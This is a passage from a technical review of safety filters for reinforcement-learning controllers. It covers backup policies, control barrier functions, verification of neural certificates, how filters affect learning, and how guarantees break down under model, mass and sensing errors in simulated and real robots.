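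In one of their simulations, a robot has to travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy drives the robot into a side pocket. With MPS or a backup CBF, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it retreated once, then left when a plan with a later switch to the backup policy passed the check. Gatekeeper left the nominal policy in control 87.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% for MPS and 28.8% for the backup CBF.

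In a highway simulation, the backup policy was to change to an empty lane on the far side of another vehicle. The car's own lane was clear, but MPS and the backup CBF still made it change lanes. Gatekeeper never intervened. Each result is an average of only five simulated trials. Dimitra Panagou, who co-wrote the review, also helped develop gatekeeper.

The extra freedom also depends on longer predictions. In the hallway, a gatekeeper plan could cover up to 22 seconds, compared with about 12 for MPS, and an obstacle that changed speed in that time could invalidate the plan. With a short search horizon, gatekeeper behaves much like MPS. A poor backup policy limits all the filters in the comparison. Testing the switching times one after another took about 11 milliseconds per decision in the hallway, but testing them in parallel took 1.3 milliseconds, the same as MPS.

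### Run-time assurance

Engineers used trusted backup controllers long before they applied them to neural networks. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple, verified one. A monitor watches the system and switches to the simple controller before the complex one can cause a failure. MPS and gatekeeper follow the same pattern.

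This practice is part of *run-time assurance*, which also includes filters that adjust an action instead of replacing it, such as CBFs. Hobbs and colleagues explain its appeal in aviation, where "extremely improbable" means no more than about one failure in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot realistically establish a rate that low. Run-time assurance shifts most of the verification burden to the monitor and the backup controller, which are usually simpler to verify. Hobbs and colleagues caution, however, that some confidence in the main controller is still needed.

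A well-documented example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began installing on F-16 fighters in 2014. Its backup manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, called three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took control and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

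The failed controller was a human, but Auto GCAS could respond without identifying the cause of the dive. The incident is strong evidence that a backup manoeuvre can work in a real emergency, but it provides little information about how often the system misses a danger or intervenes unnecessarily.

### Learning a barrier or a safety value

All these methods need a backup policy or a barrier function. If nobody can design a good one, a neural network can learn it.

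A *neural CBF* is a network that takes a state as input and outputs h. During training, many states are sampled, and the network is penalised wherever it breaks a CBF condition. For example, h might be positive at a failure state, or at a state where no available action satisfies ḣ ≥ −αh. Many training methods also use a verifier to search for states where the network breaks a condition, add those states to the training data, and repeat.

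A network can also learn the reachability value function. In *Safety with Agency*, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) trained a network Q(s, u) on experience from a car-racing simulator, without access to its equations of motion. Training uses the same update that computes the value function on a grid, but applies it to recorded moves. When action u takes the car from state s to state s′, training adjusts Q(s, u) towards the smaller of the safety margin at s and the highest value of Q at s′. A filter can block actions whose value is too low, or use Q in a CBF condition to correct them more gently. The paper cites learned filters for systems with hundreds of state variables.

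### Why low training error is not a proof

Suppose a network learns the function h = d − v²/10 + 1 for the car, so its estimate of the spare distance is always one metre too high. That error is small if the training data include gaps of up to 200 m. The function satisfies the condition on ḣ in every state. Its only fault is that h is positive when the car touches the wall at less than about 3.2 m/s. If the training data include few such contacts, the training loss will be close to zero, but the filter will let the car hit the wall at up to that speed.

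More samples make such a gap less likely but cannot rule it out. If a network violates a condition in one millionth of the state space, 100,000 random test states will miss the fault about 90% of the time. The learned policy may reach those states much sooner, because reward often pushes a policy towards the edge of what the filter allows.

Learned values have the same problem. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) prove that their filter is safe if the network has learned the exact value function, in which case zero is the right threshold for blocking an action. They acknowledge that the guarantee is lost when the network is imperfect, and they raise the threshold to compensate. In a simulated steering task, they chose a threshold of 67.38 by trying different settings. No episode was unsafe at that threshold, but they tested each trained network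 on only 100 episodes.

### What formal verification can handle

A verifier tries to prove that the CBF conditions hold at every point in a region, including those between the samples. Until recently, this was practical only for small networks. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method for systems with known equations of motion.

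Their program divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. In each one, it calculates linear upper and lower bounds on the quantities in the CBF conditions. A linear function on a simplex is lowest at a corner, so if the lower bound on ḣ + αh is non-negative at every corner, the condition holds throughout the simplex. The upper bound can similarly prove that the network is invalid. If neither bound is conclusive, the program cuts the simplex in two and checks each half.

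For a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, this took 1.7 seconds, compared with more than ten minutes for dReal, an established solver that works with the exact nonlinear formulas. A network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units took 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. The time also depends on the system, and one of the networks with two layers of 64 units took 36 minutes and more than three million regions. These tests ran on an old graphics card with 6 GB of memory, so better hardware would help, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

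*Monotone* systems avoid this growth. In these systems, increasing any state variable or input never decreases any state variable at the next step. The car is monotone if its state consists of its speed and closeness to the wall, because a car that starts faster and closer ends up at least as fast and as close. If the car can stop from 20 m/s with a 50 m gap, it can also stop from any lower speed with any larger gap, so one check covers all those states.

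*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses this property to verify neural certificates for much larger systems, including a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659. Under mild assumptions, the number of simulator queries grows only in proportion to the number of variables. If the algorithm finishes successfully, the certificate is formally valid, but the user must know in advance that the system is monotone. The unsafe states must also all lie in the "more" direction, as they do for a car that is too close or a road that is too full. A robot arm with obstacles on both sides does not meet this condition. Mathematicians can embed any system in a larger monotone one, but the larger system may have trajectories that the original does not, so a safe system can fail verification.

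### Checking a learned backup by simulation

If a network is too large to verify, the filter can use it to propose an escape and then check that escape by simulation. For example, at 20 m/s with a gap of 41.5 m, coasting for a tenth of a second would leave 39.5 m. The earlier network, whose estimate is one metre too high, would give this state a spare distance of +0.5 m, but simulated braking would not prevent a collision with the wall, so the filter would reject coasting.

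Bastani's recovery policy was a neural network, and his safety proof does not assume that it works well. If the policy is poor, fewer simulated recoveries succeed and the filter intervenes more often. But whenever the filter hands control to the recovery policy, an earlier simulation has shown that the policy succeeds from that state. Only the small region around the final resting state needs a proof in advance. In the cart experiment, that proof used a polynomial approximation of the dynamics, so strictly speaking the guarantee did not cover the exact system.

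The guarantee now depends on the simulation model, not the network. If the model is also learned, the guarantee is a limit on the probability of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a statistical model that predicts a range of possible next states. An action passes if the backup policy would, with high probability, return the system to a controlled-invariant set. The proof adds up the risks accepted at each step, so the guarantee weakens over longer runs.

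## What a filter does to learning and performance

Training makes a policy more likely to take actions that earn reward, and a safety filter blocks some of those actions. As one would expect, several studies have reported that this reduces task performance. The size of the loss depends on how many safe actions the filter blocks and on whether the policy was trained with the filter in place.

### Where reward gets lost

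An overcautious filter rules out behaviour that is both fast and safe. Suppose the car starts 100 m from the wall at its top speed of 20 m/s and should stop close to the wall as soon as possible. Under a perfect filter it can coast for 3 seconds and then brake fully for 4, which takes about 7 seconds in total. A filter that assumes the brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s² lets it coast for just 1 second, and the gentler braking then takes 8. Training cannot recover the extra 2 seconds, because the filter blocks every faster approach. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar effect in a learned filter for a cart that balances a pole. Leaving one term out of the filter's training objective still produced a good filter, but the controller performed worse, which the paper attributes to the filter being valid but restrictive.

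A policy can also lose reward if it is trained without the filter and the filter is added afterwards. The policy repeatedly drives the machine towards a limit and the filter repeatedly corrects it, so the machine moves in jerks, called *chattering*. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the loss on a simulated drone flying a figure-eight. A policy trained without a filter scored 222 of a possible 250 points on its own, but only 200 once they added a predictive safety filter. The constraint itself caused part of that loss, because the figure-eight extended slightly beyond the permitted area. But a policy trained with the filter scored 214 with it on, so most of the loss seems to come from the mismatch between policy and filter.

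*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points to the underlying cause. A filter that picks the allowed action nearest to the current one ignores the reward that follows. The robot that halted in front of a round obstacle is an extreme case. A policy that trains with the filter can learn to steer around the obstacle earlier.

### The optimality theorem

Oh and colleagues argue that none of this is inherent in filtering. In a paper released in October 2025 and published in conference proceedings in July 2026, they prove that a filter need not reduce reward any more than the safety requirement itself does.

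The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. When the policy proposes action a in state s, the filter outputs φ(s, a), and the environment responds to that output. The learner therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r(s, φ(s, a)) and next-state probabilities P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)). The theorem has these premises, apart from technical conditions on the sets involved:

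1. The filter is perfect, so it blocks unsafe actions and nothing else, and it stays the same over time.
2. Every training episode starts in Ω, the largest controlled-invariant set.
3. The environment's transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
4. The return discounts future rewards, with γ below 1.
5. The same filter stays on after training.

Under these premises, the system never leaves Ω during training, whatever the learning algorithm does. An algorithm that provably converges in ordinary decision processes also converges in the filtered one if its usual conditions on exploration and step size still hold there. If the learned policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process, the policy and filter together achieve a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

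The last claim follows from the equation for the best achievable return from each state:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] ].

The filter never outputs an unsafe action, and it outputs any safe action the policy proposes. Maximizing over all proposed actions a is therefore the same as maximizing over the safe actions alone. The filtered problem and the problem restricted to safe actions lead to the same equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1.

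For the car at 20 m/s with a gap of 41 m, the filter always outputs braking of between about 2.5 and 5 m/s². A policy restricted to safe actions would choose from the same range. The best return is the same whether the filter replaces coasting with gentle or full braking, because the policy can propose the better of the two itself.

The theorem compares the best filtered policy with the best *safe* policy. A policy that may crash occasionally can collect more reward than either, so requiring safety can still reduce performance. The theorem also doesn't cover a policy trained without the filter. The argument extends to a filter that enforces a smaller controlled-invariant set, but the best filtered policy then only matches the best policy confined to that set. This is why the car with the cautious filter needs 9 seconds.

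### Premises that practice lacks

Ω is too hard to compute for most machines, so few have a perfect filter. CBF filters block some safe actions, and learned filters may also let unsafe ones through. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to their own learned filter, but state that it gives no guarantee for the controller they deploy.

Their filter also keeps learning alongside the policy, so the environment changes during training. They hold the filter fixed during each policy update, but this only reduces the problem. Finally, the learner has to find a nearly optimal policy. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about optimal policies in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, but concede that it offers limited practical guidance because learners rarely find such policies when states and actions are continuous.

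### The test on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a small simulated car from Safety-Gymnasium, with two driven wheels and a free-rolling one at the back. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed target among four pillars inside a square wall, and a violation means hitting a pillar or crossing the wall. In the Circle task, the car earns reward for driving fast along a circle, and only crossing the wall is a violation.

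The car's observations contain 40 or more numbers, far too many to compute the safety value on a grid. The researchers therefore trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates the safety value over two million simulated steps, and built two filters from them. The *value filter* compares the network's estimate with a threshold, chosen for each task by trying several settings. The *rollout filter* works like model predictive shielding and gives the fallback policy up to 100 steps to bring the car to a safe stop.

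Each method was trained five times, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. No run with the rollout filter had any violations. The value filter allowed some violations because of errors in the network, but fewer than either unfiltered method, CPO or plain soft actor-critic (SAC). CPO had the most violations on Goal and SAC the most on Circle.

On Goal, both filtered policies ended with about the same return as plain SAC. CPO's return was much lower at that point and caught up only after much longer training. On Circle, the rollout filter learned fastest and produced the highest return. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving faster along the circle tends to bring an unfiltered car into the wall, so the filter prevents many wasted episodes. CPO earned little return on this task within the training budget, and even after longer training it only matched SAC and the value filter.

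These results are good evidence that a filter can leave performance intact, but the conditions were favourable. The car can stop almost anywhere, which gives the rollout filter an easy escape to check. The SAC agent used for comparison also had an incentive to avoid violations, because an episode ended at the first one and the agent lost all later reward. The violation counts exclude the two million steps used to build the filters.

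Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test, training a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints to walk while keeping clear of a protected region. With their learned filter, the robot kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter. Its safety rate was 99.95%, so the protection was not absolute.

### Which action gets the credit

The theorem concerns what a policy can eventually achieve. How easily the policy reaches that performance depends partly on what the learner records. After each step, the learner records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If the filter changed the action, the learner could record either the proposed action or the one the machine carried out.

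Suppose the policy proposes coasting at 20 m/s with a gap of 41 m, and the filter brakes fully instead. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes four ways to record this step:

| Method | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Coasting | What braking earned |
| Adaption penalty | Coasting | What braking earned, minus a penalty |
| Safe action | Full braking | What braking earned |
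| Both | One record for each action | With the penalty for coasting, without it for braking |

The naive record is accurate if the filter counts as part of the environment, since proposing to coast does lead to braking. *On-policy* algorithms also need this record, because they adjust the probability of the action that the current policy chose. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose, so, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues put it, they can treat the filter as an expert and record its action.

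The naive record makes coasting towards the wall look exactly as good as braking. The safe-action record contains no unsafe actions, so the network's value estimates for them are guesses, and an algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimate may choose one the machine has never carried out.

### When the learning signal goes flat

Markgraf and colleagues call it *action aliasing* when a filter turns many proposed actions into one executed action. For a car travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 50 m, a CBF filter with α = 1 requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s². Whether the policy proposes braking at 2 m/s², coasting or accelerating at 2 m/s², the car brakes at 2.5 m/s². The next state and the reward are identical, so an accurate value network gives all three proposals the same value.

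Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of that value. Suppose the best action here is to brake at 3 m/s², but the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². Every proposal from there to braking at 2.5 m/s² has the same value, so the slope is zero and the policy doesn't change. With several action variables, the value is flat only in the direction straight out of the safe set. If a robot may approach a wall at no more than 2 m/s, the filter reduces proposals of 3, 4 and 5 m/s towards it to 2 m/s, but the speed along the wall still affects the reward.

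An engineer can also make the filter the last layer of the policy network and differentiate through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way, but learning differs. The derivative of the filter layer is exactly zero in the blocked direction, while a value network has to learn the plateau from data, and its errors may leave enough slope for training to continue. They compared the two designs on four tasks using TD3, an algorithm whose policy chooses actions without randomness. The filter layer was slightly better at balancing a pendulum, clearly worse on the other three tasks, and took about 4 to 12 times as long to train. The two designs gave identical results with A2C, an on-policy algorithm whose value network estimates the value of states only.

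### Penalising corrections

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. A common choice is w|u − u_safe|², where u is the proposal, u_safe is the corrected action and w is a weight. In the example at 50 m, the penalty is 0.25w for braking at 2 m/s², 6.25w for coasting and 20.25w for accelerating. The reward, which was flat across these proposals, now increases as they get closer to the safe actions.

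In theory the penalty costs nothing, because an optimal policy can propose the safe action itself and never pay. In practice the weight matters a great deal, as these results from Markgraf and colleagues show. Each cell gives the average return, followed by the average number of interventions by the filter:

| Task and algorithm | No penalty | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, A2C | −177 / 170 | −25 / 0.5 | −156 / 39 |
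| Quadrotor, TD3 | −49 / 194 | −44 / 64 | −43 / 46 |
| Pendulum, TD3 | −12 / 0.01 | −29 / 0 | −45 / 0 |
| Navigation, A2C | −19 / 57 | −41 / 97 | −56 / 100 |

On the pendulum with A2C, a moderate penalty greatly improved a policy that had relied on the filter almost constantly, but a larger penalty reversed most of that improvement. With TD3, the filter hardly ever intervened on the same task, so the penalty had nothing to correct and only did harm. In the navigation task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles, the penalty lowered the return and, surprisingly, made interventions more frequent.

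Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a squared penalty, filtered every action during training, and started episodes only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan. In the table, α is the weight of their correction penalty, and the last column gives the share of training steps that broke a constraint.

| Drone's training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training violations |
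|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| No filter, small penalty for violations | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.2% |

With the filter, the best result is only 2% above that of the policy trained with an ordinary penalty for violations, well within the variation between runs. The gains are clearer in training, where violations almost disappeared. The few that remained occurred because the filter used soft constraints. In a related comparison, filtered training passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps, though each step took about five times as long to compute. On a real drone, policies trained with the filter earned up to 316 of 375 points, compared with 264 for plain training and 312 for training with a penalty for violations. Each figure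 comes from five flights.

The third column shows how much some of these policies depended on the filter. With α = 1, the policy that performed best with the filter lost 85% of its return without it. With α = 10, the average return stayed the same. But every policy in the study violated constraints without the filter, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing it.

### When the filter comes off

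A humanoid robot's limited onboard computing power and noisy position estimates are still practical reasons to remove the filter after training. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the filter only during training. It also adds a reward term that penalises a proposed action both for breaking the CBF condition and for differing from the filtered action.

They tested each ingredient separately on a simulated point that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. These are success rates over 1,000 random layouts:

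| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy that had trained with only the filter did worse than one that had never had any protection. The filter had corrected every unsafe action the policy proposed during training, so those proposals brought no penalty, whereas the unprotected policy had experienced collisions.

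Nearly all of the safety that remained after the filter was removed came from the reward term. Adding the filter to the reward term raised the success rate by less than one percentage point, which could be chance in 1,000 tests. The filter seems to help more when the motion is randomly disturbed. The combined method then succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 87.6% for the reward term alone. The filter also prevented violations during training, which the reward term alone cannot do.

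Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation with both ingredients and ran the real robot without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high, where a robot running a policy trained with neither ingredient caught its feet and stumbled. The team reported no failure rate for these demonstrations and compared the ingredients separately only on the simulated point.

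Another reason to drop the filter for teams of robots is that a joint filter needs every robot's state and proposed action, and for 20 robots the calculation takes a third of the time between actions. But Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, report that robots trained with SAC and such a filter collided in 98% of episodes after it was removed. They attribute this to aliasing, which leads the algorithm to overvalue unsafe proposals, and to training data with almost no examples of how to get out of a near-collision, because the filter prevents them all.

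Their method addresses both. The policy learns only from executed actions, with an algorithm that never evaluates actions missing from the data. The computer also generates artificial states in which robots are about to collide, computes the filter's action in each one, and trains the policy to imitate it, so no robot has to enter those states.

For robots that choose their velocity directly, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that small imitation errors do not build up. If the policy never violates the CBF condition by more than ν, the barrier h never falls below −ν/α. With α = 1 per second and a 10 cm margin around each obstacle, a robot could always exceed the filter's limit on approach speed by just under 0.1 m/s and still not touch anything. But training measures only the average error over the generated states. Bounding the collision probability also requires assuming that those states cover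 the ones the robots reach.

Policies that observed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes across six set-ups, while policies that observed the whole scene collided in up to 8% of episodes. CBF-RL, a method designed for single robots, collided in at most 4% of episodes with one robot but in up to 67% with three.

A filter used only in training therefore keeps the training safe but does little to make the policy safe. The policy learns safety when unsafe proposals lower its score, or when it gets explicit examples of what to do near danger. Even then, it is an ordinary neural network, and its failure rate can only be measured by testing. If the filter can run on the machine, it is better to keep it, since a policy that relies on its filter does no harm as long as the filter works. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment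 so that the policy learns strategies that rarely trigger it.

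## When the assumptions behind a guarantee fail

The proof behind a safety filter depends on assumptions about the starting state, the model, disturbances, sensing, the failure set and timing. When one of these assumptions is false, the filter usually cannot detect this, and it keeps checking actions against its model and approving them.

### Errors at the edge of the safe set

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m, the edge of the set that a perfect filter protects if the brakes deliver 5 m/s². Reward for speed often drives a policy to this edge, where the filter commands full braking. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car's speed v at the wall satisfies

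v² = 20² − 2 × 4 × 40 = 80,

so it hits the wall at about 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h. The filter cannot correct the error on the way, since it is already demanding all the braking there is.

In general, a car that is s metres short of its true stopping distance hits the wall at √(2as), where a is its real deceleration. Other errors at the same boundary have similar effects:

| Error | Distance needed | Distance available | Speed at the wall |
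|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes deliver 4 m/s² | 50 m | 40 m | 8.9 m/s |
| Sensor over-reads the gap by 2 m | 40 m | 38 m | 4.5 m/s |
| Sensor under-reads the speed by 1 m/s | 44.1 m | 40 m | 6.4 m/s |
| Braking starts 0.1 seconds late | 40 m | 38 m | 4.5 m/s |
| Weak brakes and over-read gap together | 50 m | 38 m | 9.8 m/s |

Impact speed grows with the square root of the shortfall, so even small errors have a disproportionate effect. A shortfall of 10 cm still means an impact at 1 m/s.

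The cautious remedy is to design the filter for braking of 4 m/s². The car then needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, a quarter more than before, and with a gap of 40 m it may drive no faster than 17.9 m/s. An approach that starts 100 m from the wall takes 7.5 seconds instead of 7. This slowdown is modest, but the allowances add up. Also allowing for a 2 m error in the gap and a delay of 0.1 seconds raises the required gap to 54 m, although the three worst cases rarely coincide. The new guarantee still fails if braking falls below 4 m/s². If ice reduces it to 3 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s that starts braking 50 m from the wall hits it at 10 m/s.

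### A model that fits only one policy

The car's designer can measure the brakes, but for many robots, engineers learn the whole model from data and set the margin according to its errors on additional data. Kushwaha and Biron (2026) studied how reliable such margins are in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*. They released the study in May 2026, then audited it and repeated it in full. The third version, dated December 2, replaces the earlier results.

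A *Koopman* model turns nonlinear motion into approximately linear motion by adding variables. It computes a list z of features from the state, including the state variables and many nonlinear functions of them. It predicts the next list as Az + Bu, where u is the action and A and B are matrices fitted to recorded steps. For a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) in three dimensions, Kushwaha and Biron used 256 nonlinear functions and 80,000 steps. The linear form keeps the filter's quadratic program simple, and solving it takes less than 0.2 milliseconds.

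The filter applies a discrete-time CBF condition, with slack, to each protected limit and tightens the condition by a margin. The margin is set to cover 95% of the model's prediction errors on a calibration set.

The margins covered 95% of errors for the policy that collected the data, but a far smaller share for the policies that reinforcement learning later produced. The table shows the share of errors within the margin, first for the median policy and then for the worst one. Walker and HalfCheetah are simulated legged robots with a speed limit.

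| Task | Original data: median | Worst | More varied actions: median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor 2D, hold position | 72% | 3% | 96% | 18% |
| Quadrotor 2D, follow a path | 54% | 18% | 88% | 39% |
| Quadrotor 3D, hold position | 80% | 10% | 96% | 85% |
| Quadrotor 3D, follow a path | 31% | 15% | 93% | 78% |
| Walker | 23% | 7% | 64% | 29% |
| HalfCheetah | 18% | 0% | 53% | 2% |

The cause was how the data had been collected. A trained policy drove the robot with only a little random noise added to its actions, so the state almost completely determined the action. Such data cannot separate the effect of the action from the effect of the state. For example, a driver might always brake in proportion to the car's speed, at 2 m/s² when the speed is 20 m/s. Two models would fit recordings of this driver perfectly, one in which the brakes slow the car and another in which the brakes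 do nothing and the car loses a tenth of its speed every second by itself. If a different driver coasts at 20 m/s, the second model predicts that the car will lose about 2 m/s over the next second, but the car does not slow down at all.

A further test supports this explanation. When Kushwaha and Biron fitted the model to data from one of the policies on which it had failed, the margin covered 96% of the errors in that policy's other episodes. A larger margin would not have been enough, because the margin at times required a larger correction than the motors could provide. The ratio of the largest correction the filter could make to the margin it had to overcome fell as low as 0.71.

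To fix this, they added much stronger noise during data collection, with a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.02 to 0.05. They also calibrated on separate episodes and corrected an error in how the model treated angles. In one episode the drone's heading had passed from +180 to −180 degrees, and this apparent jump distorted the entire fit. Coverage for the median policy rose to between 88% and 96% on the quadrotors. It improved much less on the legged robots, probably because the features describe contact with the ground poorly.

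Coverage below 95% can be dangerous only when the machine is near a limit, because the margin doesn't matter elsewhere. The quadrotors were near a limit on at most 3% of steps, but Walker was near one on 69% and HalfCheetah on 99%, because a runner that earns reward for speed stays at its speed limit. For these two robots, the filter raises its margin during training after each error that exceeds it and lowers it slightly after every other error. With a fixed margin, Walker would have exceeded its speed limit on 32% of steps instead of 2.4%, and HalfCheetah on 72% instead of zero.

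### Limits that nobody encoded

Using the repaired models, Kushwaha and Biron trained policies with soft actor-critic (SAC) and the filter on. They tested the policies on holding a position and following a path with each of three systems: a cart balancing a pole, a quadrotor flying in two dimensions, and a quadrotor flying in three. In 1,500 test episodes, no policy violated a limit that had a barrier in the filter. Policies trained with SAC alone violated such a limit in up to 58% of episodes, depending on the task.

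The benchmark also scored limits that had no barrier. On the 3D path-following task, the only barrier was a minimum altitude, and the filtered policies exceeded limits on speed, angle or rotation on 12.6% of steps. On the 3D task of holding a position, they did so on 6.3% of steps. Both rates are close to those for SAC without a filter. Policies trained with a Lagrangian method stayed within all the limits on these two tasks, because their cost included violations of every limit.

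Adding the missing barriers for two of the drone's angles cut the violating steps from 12.6% to 8.1% but lowered the return from 213 to 200. When a barrier for forward speed was added, it did not hold, and a fifth of the episodes broke a protected limit. The drone must tilt before it can change speed, so the action affects speed only indirectly.

Kushwaha and Biron got better results by combining the two kinds of constraint. They kept the filter and added a Lagrange multiplier on the total cost. On both 3D tasks, violations of any limit fell to 0.0% of steps, and the return matched that of the Lagrangian method alone. On the pole-balancing tasks, the combination had no unsafe episodes, while the Lagrangian method alone had unsafe episodes 3.6% and 9.6% of the time. Limits without a barrier are still constrained only on average, which is weaker protection than a barrier gives but much better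 than none.

Neither method covers a danger that is missing from both the barriers and the cost. More data or a better model will not fix this omission, because the filter's calculations are already correct for the specification it was given. Someone has to think of the missing limit or notice it in a test that measures more than the filter's own conditions.

### A drone that is 5% too heavy

Kushwaha and Biron then changed the simulated machines without changing the policies or filters. When the quadrotor was 5% heavier, the filtered policies went below the minimum altitude in every episode of both 3D tasks. Lagrangian policies also failed every time, and policies trained with a fixed penalty failed in 65% and 73% of episodes.

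To test whether errors in the learned model explained the failures, the researchers replaced it with the benchmark's own physical equations for the normal drone. This model's one-step errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller, yet the heavier drone still failed every time. The equations did not account for the extra mass. The drone's thrust can vary by only 10% around what it needs to hover at its normal weight, so the extra mass used up half of the available correction.

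The remaining half was enough to hover, so the heavier drone could have stayed up. Margins two to eight times larger reduced its failures from 100% to between 0% and 16%, depending on the policy, and barely reduced return. The calibrated margin was too small because the calibration had included only drones of the normal weight.

When the drone had 5% less mass, 26% of the episodes in the 3D position-holding task were unsafe with the learned model, compared with 4% with the physical model.

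A margin cannot help if the filter intervenes too late. In the Point Run 0 navigation task, a robot runs along a corridor and has to turn before it can push away from a wall. The filter checks only one step ahead, and by the time its condition becomes active, no single action satisfies it. The program then used slack on 10.6% of steps, and 26% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 16% for the Lagrangian method. The filter failed because the barriers, although they covered every scored limit, did not describe a controlled-invariant set.

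Derajić saw a milder version of this problem on a real robot with a learned barrier. The guarantee required a static environment, an accurate model, full knowledge of the state, a valid barrier and zero slack. During the run, the barrier value briefly became negative. A physical safety margin around the robot prevented a collision while the filter restored a positive value.

### Errors in perception

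A filter acts on the state its sensors report. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that standard CBF filters implicitly assume full perception of the environment. In practice, a neural network often estimates the distance to an obstacle from a camera image. Garg and colleagues warn that if this estimator and the filter are designed separately, the combination may not keep the system safe, even if each works well alone.

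If the designer knows the largest possible error, the filter can allow for it. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the estimated state is never further than ε from the true one. They evaluate the ordinary CBF condition at the estimate and subtract the most by which the truth could be worse:

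∇h·f + ∇h·g u − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|) ≥ −αh.

The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ are upper limits on how fast ∇h·f, αh and ∇h·g can change with the state. For a robot that chooses its velocity directly and may approach a wall at no more than αh, only L₂ matters. With α = 1 and an error of up to 0.2 m, a measured distance of 2 m allows an approach speed of 1.8 m/s instead of 2 m/s. The term with |u| appears when the effect of the action depends on the state, as the effect of braking on the car's h depends on its speed. A large correction then adds uncertainty, and there may be no action that satisfies the condition.

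In a simulation of a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that balances itself, Dean and colleagues estimated position and tilt from camera images. The vehicle left its safe set under the ordinary filter but stayed inside it under the robust one, which was built for errors of up to 0.2. But the largest error during the robust run was 0.201, so the assumption was slightly false even in the demonstration. Dean and colleagues also note that machine learning research mostly studies average error, while this guarantee needs an error bound that holds in every state.

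An error bound from familiar scenes can fail badly in unfamiliar ones. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, trained a network to locate round obstacles from the laser scans of a small simulated race car. They then placed squares, triangles and stars in its path, all of them much larger than the circles. They compared a standard filter with one whose margin grows when the network is unsure:

| Filter and obstacles | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
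|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, familiar shapes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard, unfamiliar shapes | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Adaptive, uncertainty from one network | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Adaptive, uncertainty from several networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

Each row covers 1,000 simulated runs. A second test used a four-legged robot with a camera. With the standard filter, the robot collided in 2% of trials when the image was clear and the obstacle was a sphere, and in 97% when the image was washed out, as in fog, and the obstacle was a cube. With either adaptive filter, it had no collisions in the 100 foggy trials.

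Yun and Azizan set the adaptive margin by multiplying each measurement's uncertainty score by the largest ratio of error to score found in calibration. One score measures how much several trained networks disagree. On the unfamiliar shapes, this disagreement was so large that the car often did not move. The other score worked much better, even though the true distance to the obstacle lay within the margin on only about 21% of measurements, and the true angle on 54%. The theorem therefore does not explain the zero collisions, and Yun and Azizan describe their evidence as empirical.

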